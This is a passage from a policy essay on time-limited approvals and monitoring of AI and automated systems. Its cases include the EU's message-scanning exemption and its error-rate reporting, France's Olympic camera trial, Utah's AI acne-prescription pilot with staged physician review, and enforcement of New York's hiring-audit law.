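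| Yubo | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% | 0.6%, then 0% |
| Meta | Items restored after users appealed | 0.32% | 0.12% | The same |
| LinkedIn | Reversals as a share of appeals | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | None |
| Microsoft | No rate, for lack of data | None | None | None |

If Meta wrongly flags someone who doesn't appeal, it counts that as a correct detection. Suppose Meta made 100,000 mistakes among the 3.6 million items it acted on in 2023. Its true error rate would be 2.8%, but it would still report 0.32% because it restored only 11,600 items.

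The last column shows how much the method matters. It divides the accounts that Google and Yubo reinstated after appeals by the number of accounts or cases they had acted on. Yubo's rate for 2023 falls from 20% to 0.6%. Google's rises between the two years, although by its own method it fell. (This is only a rough calculation, since Google reinstated just 10 accounts in 2023 and 19 in 2024.)

Rejected flags indicate how accurate the software is before human review, while successful appeals give a minimum for the mistakes that reached users. But ranking companies by the official figures would make Meta's software seem more than 60 times as accurate as Yubo's. The tasks also differ, since Google's figures cover only matching against known material, while Yubo's cover new images and grooming, which are much harder to recognise.

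The Commission confuses two kinds of error rate when it writes that one classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, so at 99% precision, one flag in 100 is wrong. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent items that the software flags, and it can't be worked out from precision alone. The two differ greatly when almost everything scanned is innocent. In 2024 Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. Software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent items would have raised about 9.6 million false alarms, more than 350 for each real find. Matching against known images is wrong far less often, and the Commission cites an estimate of at most 1 error in 50 billion for one widely used tool.

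The law also did not require the companies to report how much abuse their software missed, so a company could lower its error rate by flagging only the most obvious cases.

National governments also had to supply figures, and theirs were worse. The companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that forwards them to the police in each country. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, while Poland counted 117. Germany said it had identified 19,344 child victims in 2024, but this may include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC's reports, and reported six.

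### Was the exemption proportionate?

The Commission also had to assess whether the benefit to children justified the intrusion into everyone's messages. It says in its evaluation that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", then concludes that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". That conclusion is weak support for renewal, because data this incomplete would give few indications either way. The companies had not said whether they used the least intrusive technology available or had carried out the privacy assessments that the law required.

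If an expiry date shifts the burden of proof, missing evidence should count against renewal. The Commission proposed a two-year extension on 19 December 2025, 22 days after approving the evaluation.

The case for renewal doesn't depend on a precise error rate, though. NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, and Meta alone acted on 1.5 million items in 2024. The Commission argues that abuse harms each child so much that it would be wrong to judge the exemption by whether it rescues a required number. In March 2026 Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, expressed grave concern about the coming expiry, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. A child whose abuse goes undetected also has no equivalent of the appeal open to a wrongly flagged user.

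Critics answer that the scanning covers everybody, including people who aren't suspected of anything. More reports also don't help a child if the police can't act on them. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to work through reports, some of which had been waiting since 2018. The permission was also covering less and less. NCMEC's reports from chat, messaging and email services in the EU fell from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024, partly because services were adopting end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from reading users' messages.

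### Lapse and return

Birgit Sippel, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a narrower, one-year renewal that would let companies look only for known images, according to Agence Europe's *MEP Birgit Sippel proposing to extend derogation from ePrivacy Directive*. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension with limits, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation* reports. The member states wanted the Commission's proposal unchanged. Talks collapsed five days after the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*.

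The Parliament voted again on 26 March. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the campaigner Patrick Breyer as saying that the Parliament rejected automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote. The exemption expired on 3 April.

The disagreement was partly about whether companies should be free to use classifiers as well as hash matching. Separate error rates for the two technologies would have been directly relevant, but no company had supplied them.

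The centre-right EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* says the lapse created an "unprecedented online blind spot". On 23 July, nearly four months after the expiry, the member states adopted a new exemption that runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that it allows scanning for new images and grooming but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, including those on WhatsApp and Signal. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France accepted the law to avoid further delay but objected that its wording on encryption was too broad.

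The expiry date forced a second look, and the Parliament used it to change the terms. But legislators had little more evidence than before. The lapse could now provide better evidence of the scanning's effect than anything in the two evaluations, if officials establish which companies stopped scanning and for how long. They could then compare the number of useful reports before, during and after the gap.

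The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), repeats the duty to report errors for each technology. It gives the Commission three months to produce another standard form, which could finally define what counts as an error. But the timetable leaves less time to act on the Commission's next evaluation, which is due in early 2028, 18 months after the law took effect and about two months before the exemption expires. The previous evaluation came four months before the expiry date, and legislators still missed that deadline. The companies' second annual reports are due at the end of January 2028, so the Commission may have time to analyse only one round of data.

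### France's Olympic cameras

France arranged a more independent evaluation of its temporary permission. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed AI to analyse live camera images at large public events until 31 March 2025. The software alerted a human operator when it detected, for example, a person on a railway track, and it was not allowed to recognise faces. The same law created an evaluation committee that included members of parliament.

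The Comité d'évaluation's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

| What the software looked for | Committee's judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People or vehicles in forbidden areas | Mostly satisfactory | False alerts: 21% at RATP, 26% at SNCF |
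| Movement in the wrong direction | Mostly satisfactory | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false |
| Dense crowds | Mostly satisfactory | False alerts: 12% at RATP, 10% for the Paris police |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | False alerts: 78% at RATP, 67% at SNCF |
| Firearms (Cannes only) | Uneven | Missed some police weapons at first, then improved |
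| Fires | Very poor | Confused fires with car lights and illuminated signs |
| People who had fallen | Very poor | In Cannes, mistook the pavement for a person |

Even correct alerts were seldom useful. During the Olympics, RATP's software correctly detected 1,222 intrusions, of which 11 mattered in practice. At the Cannes film festival, the system raised 37,194 alarms, and none of those staff handled required sending anyone out. Officers went out for only one of its weapon alerts, at the city's Christmas market, which was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

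The committee attributes this partly to the huge police presence, which meant someone on the spot had usually already seen the problem. The software was more helpful on a large, uninhabited island near one Olympic venue, which had no permanent patrols. Ranchordás describes this difficulty with trials in unusual settings. The committee says the trial can't support any general conclusion about AI surveillance.

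The committee was independent, but the operators' choices also limited what it could learn. Each operator devised its own indicators, and the Paris police collected no statistics during the Olympics. RATP set the threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts. The committee repeatedly asked operators to check samples of footage for events that the software had missed, but they rarely did. It would also have liked staff to test whether the software detected an unattended bag or a person walking into a forbidden area, just as planted errors can be used to test a human reviewer.

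### How France decided what to do next

The committee declined to recommend whether to drop, extend or make permanent the use of the software, saying that choice was political. Some politicians and officials had already decided. In September 2024, four months before the report, the head of the Paris police told members of parliament that he strongly favoured renewal.

Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai 2023*, reviewed the trial for the Sénat, the upper house. According to the Sénat's summary of their work, the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. The summary also lists reasons to extend the trial, including that all four users had praised the technology and the committee had found no violation of civil liberties. The Assemblée nationale also concluded in a report that it was premature to judge the technology.

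Extending the trial was defensible because the system in Cannes improved once staff had more time to adjust it, and quieter events would be a better test. But weak evidence can justify one extension after another if each new trial is as badly measured as the last. CNIL has warned against using experiments to get people used to intrusive surveillance.

Parliament added an extension of the trial to a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the original bill. The permission had already expired, so it stayed lapsed for a procedural reason unrelated to how well the software worked. Members of the Assemblée nationale later took up the trial again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

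### What an expiry date needs

Legislators have to define the data before the permission begins. For message scanning, they could require each company to have two people check a random sample of 1,000 flags from each technology every year, and to report the share that were wrong and the total number of items scanned. To estimate how much abuse the software misses, the companies could test it on a set of verified examples held by an authorised body. The evaluation should be ready about a year before the expiry date, so legislators have time to ask for missing figures.

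The evaluator should be independent and have the power to demand tests. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy recommends an independent reviewer whose report goes to the legislature. The Commission, by contrast, evaluated an exemption it wanted to extend until its own proposal for a permanent law passed. France's committee was independent but could only request tests from the operators, not require them. An evaluator can leave the political choice to politicians and still say plainly whether the evidence meets a standard they set at the start.

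Legislators must also be willing to let the law lapse, which is hardest when a lapse would do serious harm. Few want to be responsible for ending a programme that protects children, and the companies know it. A smaller penalty may be more credible, such as ending the exemption only for companies that do not report properly, or only for technologies without a measured error rate. Hash matching could then continue while a classifier with no published figures had to stop. Underhill and Ayres included a related design in their experiment, a *conditional sunset* that depends on an evaluation of the law. Legislators could combine it with staged permissions that have numerical gates.

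Sunset clauses require money and legislative time, and companies may hesitate to invest in a system that could become illegal in two years. A sunset clause makes most sense for a permission that affects many people and rests on an assumption that somebody can test before the permission expires. A two-year limit would be of little use if the evidence takes five years to appear, because legislators would have to decide at least twice before they had it.

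## How can an approval be written so that a failed safeguard is noticed?

An expiry date fixes when legislators must review a permission. But a safeguard can fail the week after a renewal, and the failure may go unnoticed until the next one. Planners and safety engineers address this problem by writing down the assumptions behind a decision, then attaching a measurement to each one that matters.

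### From assumptions to indicators

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army in the late 1980s. Planners take an existing plan and work through five steps:

1. List the *load-bearing* assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which plausible events could break while the plan is running.
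3. Choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that would show an assumption failing.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

For the teenagers' chatbot, one load-bearing assumption is that the filter recognises harmful replies. This assumption is vulnerable because the company keeps changing the model. A rise in harmful replies that the filter misses would be a signpost, retesting the filter before each change would be a shaping action, and keeping the old model ready would be a hedge. The Army used the method for long-range planning, so planners evidently find it workable. It is harder to say whether the method helps them notice failures sooner, because that would take a comparison with similar plans made without it.

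Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, adapted the idea to safety in a 2015 paper on *leading indicators*, measurements that warn of an accident before it happens. Companies often pick generic ones. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, managers were reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, but the number of slips and falls is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Leveson derives the indicators from the assumptions engineers made when they designed the safeguards. For each assumption, the company records how and when staff will check it and what they will do if it has failed. For example, if a collision warning in an aircraft helps only when pilots obey it, the airline should check flight recordings to see how often they do. Most of the support for her method comes from worked examples like this one.

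UL 4600, a voluntary standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products first published in 2020, adds a threshold. The company writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. It attaches *safety performance indicators* to the argument's claims. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false as written, and the company has to correct the product or the argument. Suppose Waymo had claimed that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses. Every violation would have counted against the claim, even though nobody was hurt. Waymo would also have had to record how often its cars met a stopped bus, the figure missing from its dispute with Austin. Some self-driving companies, including the truck operator Aurora, have drawn on the standard. But companies choose their own thresholds,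 and outsiders seldom see them.

*Dynamic safety cases* use software to link such indicators to the argument, so that a bad reading automatically flags every claim that depends on that indicator. Engineers first proposed them for conventional systems. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted them to the most advanced AI models, combining automatic consistency checks on the argument with indicators like those in UL 4600. They demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks. The demonstration shows that engineers can build the links, but not that a developer would notice a real failure sooner. The method also requires numerical claims, which developers' safety frameworks mostly lack.

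### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's app diagnose acne in adults and prescribe skin treatments without a doctor's visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and disclaims any "endorsement or approval" by the state, but it is an approval in practice because it permits something that Utah's rules would otherwise prevent.

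The main safeguard is physician review, which loosens in stages. The trade press and the state describe the stages differently. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Trade press | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
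| 2 | The AI prescribes alone for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | The AI prescribes alone, and physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% |

Bruce counts the 500 patients from the start of the pilot, so the second stage ends with the 500th. Suppose that reading is correct, each patient gets one prescription, and the physicians find no serious error in the first 100. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors is then probably below about 3%. If they still find none by the 500th patient, the rate is probably below about 0.6%.

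These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. But a service that issued 2,000 prescriptions a month at a rate of 0.6% would make serious errors in 12 of them, and a clean record over 500 patients can't rule that out. If physicians catch only half of the serious errors, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

Limits this loose are reasonable for acne, though the same 0.6% would be alarming for a blood thinner. The app may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and the state prohibits it from ordering isotretinoin, a more dangerous acne drug taken by mouth.

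### The conditions for loosening review

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no *hard stops* "across hundreds of cases", according to the state. A hard stop is a rule that makes the software refuse a patient or pass the case to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant.

The 95% mark is useful for catching a poor tool. If physicians would agree with 90% of a tool's prescriptions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. A tool with a true rate of 96% would fail a 100-case test about one time in five, which is a good reason to use several hundred cases. The mark is less useful for detecting dangerous errors, because an AI could meet it while making one serious error in every 50 prescriptions.

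How strict the hard-stop condition is depends largely on how many patients should have triggered a stop. If only 10 of the first 500 patients were pregnant and the software stopped all 10, its true miss rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as about a quarter. The company could test this better by submitting fictional applications. If the software stopped all of 300 invented patients who mentioned a pregnancy in different ways, its miss rate for patients like those would probably be below 1%.

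Utah changed a similar condition in an earlier pilot that uses Doctronic's software to renew existing prescriptions. Originally, the AI could qualify to prescribe without advance review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250. If the original 250 had covered ten groups evenly, a record with no errors would have ruled out only error rates above about 11% in any one group. With 250 in each group, it rules out rates above 1.2%.

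### What a sample could detect afterwards

In the third stage, physicians see only some of the AI's decisions. Suppose they check a random 10% of 2,000 prescriptions a month and recognise every serious error in that sample.

| True rate of serious errors | Serious errors a month | Chance that the month's sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | Over 99% |
| 0.6% | 12 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 19% |

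The sample would quickly expose a breakdown but could take many months to reveal a rare fault. It is also much weaker for a small service. With 200 prescriptions a month, physicians would check 20, and finding no errors in a month would rule out only error rates above about 14%. Checking the sample in weekly batches would find some errors sooner, but it wouldn't find more in total.

Some errors won't be visible in the sample. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, or the app asks about pregnancy in a confusing way, her record looks correct to the physician who reads it.

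Utah is also drafting a permanent law on clinical AI. Under the draft of 24 November, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed the specific decision for that patient before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, neither of the acne pilot's later stages includes meaningful review. Checking afterwards is a form of monitoring that can protect future patients, but not the one who already has the prescription.

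### Triggers, data and suspension

In the acne pilot, Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing alone, and physicians go back to approving everything. Nolla must also send the state a safety summary every month and a fuller report every quarter, covering how often physicians agreed with the AI, which hard stops it applied and what users complained about. The Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and state law requires it to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

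The agreement makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring its own activities. It also lets outside auditors vetted by the state receive patient-level records for statistical checks, so long as the company removes the patients' identities first.

This is more than most of the approvals in earlier sections contained, but the trigger depends on somebody noticing a dramatic event, so it could miss a gradual decline. If physicians' agreement with the AI slid from 97% to 91% in the third stage, they would review each case they disagreed with, but the state's FAQ gives no rate at which the AI must stop prescribing alone. Such a rate belongs in the safety protocol attached to the agreement, which nobody can change without the signatures of both the company and the state.

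About three months after the Doctronic pilot went live, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal. The company and the state had agreed to collect safety data first and most measures of benefit later, so the Office had no robust evidence that patients were better off. That order is reasonable, and it shows that the parties can change what they measure after the permission has begun.

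Outside readers also mattered. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In slides for the board, the State of Utah listed changes to the pilot, including independent validation of the company's data and the removal of a drug. The state also asked board members to help assess the pilots' performance.

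### One condition rewritten

The trade press describes the third stage's main condition in one sentence: physicians will review a weekly sample of prescriptions. A company could satisfy that by having one physician glance at five. Here is a stricter version, with invented numbers:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Premise | No more than 1 in 1,000 AI prescriptions contains a serious error, meaning one that a physician would have blocked for the patient's safety |
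| Indicator | Serious errors among sampled prescriptions, as judged by two physicians who each decide on a treatment before seeing the AI's |
| Data source | 50 prescriptions a week, which the state draws at random from the complete log |
| Trigger | Two serious errors in a four-week block of 200 prescriptions, or results more than seven days late |
| Responsible person | A named official at the Office, who must order a return to advance approval within 24 hours, and a named deputy |

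If the premise is true, two serious errors will turn up by chance in fewer than 2% of blocks, or about once every four years. If the error rate rises to 1 in 100, the trigger has about a 60% chance of firing in the first block and an 84% chance by the end of the second. To catch smaller changes, a state would have to pay for a larger sample.

Without the clause about late results, a company with bad figures would be better off sending nothing. The condition also specifies who draws the sample, because a company that picked its own 50 cases could leave out unfavorable ones.

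### Who reads the data?

New York City's Local Law 144 produces documents for an agency that isn't equipped to read them. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must commission an independent *bias audit* every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audits compare how candidates of different sexes and races fare. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and can fine employers that break it.

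In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its verdict on the enforcement, "ineffective". The figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary:

| Check | Result |
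|---|---|
| City staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits | 1 problem found |
| The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 | At least 17 potential problems that the city had missed |
| Complaints about hiring tools in two years | 2 |
| Test calls to the city's complaint line | 3 of 12 reached the right place |

City staff had the documents and found about one problem in 18, although the Comptroller's 17 were only potential problems. Two complaints in two years could have looked like evidence that employers were obeying the law, until 12 phone calls showed that most complaints would have been misdirected. Those calls tested the monitoring itself and took little effort, and the city could have made them in the law's first week.

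The 32 companies had at least published something. The city struggled to identify violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). These employers probably far outnumbered the 32. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding something. A register of every employer that uses such a tool, including those that claim an exemption, would give the city a total to compare with the number that publish audits.

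DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They include staff training, written procedures and more reviews that don't depend on a complaint.

### Verification and the power to stop

Even a skilled reader needs access to the evidence and some power to act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute is skilled, but it is not a regulator and can test companies' models only with their cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that this arrangement doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. Nor does it guarantee that anybody will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

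The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework and wants the government to close all of them. It has no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a model's use. The framework also lacks evidence of safety before release, legal powers to gain access to models, and mandatory incident reports. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

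Verification and the power to stop an activity are each much less useful without the other. METR could examine Anthropic's evidence closely but could not block a model. California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits but depended at first on the video Cruise showed it.

A British power to stop would also have limits. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, so ministers could probably stop a company from offering a model in Britain but not from building it. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which is why the committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap. For such models, verification has to come before release. The government hasn't adopted the proposals and isn't obliged to.

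### Costs, privacy and false alarms

The rewritten Utah condition would be expensive for small companies, because the number of cases needed to detect a given error rate hardly depends on a company's size. If two physicians spend five minutes each on a case and charge $150 an hour, each review costs $25. A service with 2,000 prescriptions a month would review about a tenth of them, at an average cost of $2.70 per prescription. One with 200 a month would have to review them all at $25 each, which is five times Nolla's lowest monthly fee. A regulator could let small companies that use the same software pool their samples, or it could pay for the reviews itself. Exempting small companies would leave their patients less protected against the same risk.

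Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though the city was hardly enforcing it. Whether that was a good outcome depends on whether the tools were fairer than the managers who replaced them.

The acne pilot also has a privacy problem. Utah lets auditors have patient-level data only if patients' identities are removed, but Nolla's AI bases its decisions partly on photographs of patients' faces. Cropping the photographs to the affected skin would help, though it might remove something the auditors need to see. Auditors could instead view the full photographs on the company's computers and take no copies. Deleting everything would protect patients best, but it would also remove the means of checking the system, as South Wales Police found with their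 facial recognition data.

Companies can also game an indicator without lying. One of the physicians overseeing the acne pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser. He may be conscientious, but physicians who work for a company have some reason to agree with its product, and each time they do, the agreement rate goes up. Having them choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice makes this harder, and so does planting errors for them to catch. In New York, an employer can avoid the audit entirely. The law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play that role. The exemption assumes that the managers don't just follow the tool, which the hiring experiments described earlier give good reason to doubt.

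False alarms increase with the number of indicators. One indicator that goes off by chance every four years is tolerable, but 20 like it would produce about five false alarms a year, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. An approval is better with a few indicators, each tied to a premise whose failure would change the decision, and a first response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Utah's response does little harm because patients still get their prescriptions, only more slowly, when physicians go back to approving them.

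A promise of monitoring can also lead officials to approve a product they would otherwise have refused. The data may then arrive late or not at all, as happened with most of the studies that drug companies promised the FDA in 2008. As a precaution, officials can ask before signing whether the approval would still be acceptable if nobody ever looked at the data. For acne creams, the answer may well be yes. If the answer is no, the monitoring is a safeguard the approval depends on, and the approval should be suspended automatically when a report fails to arrive.
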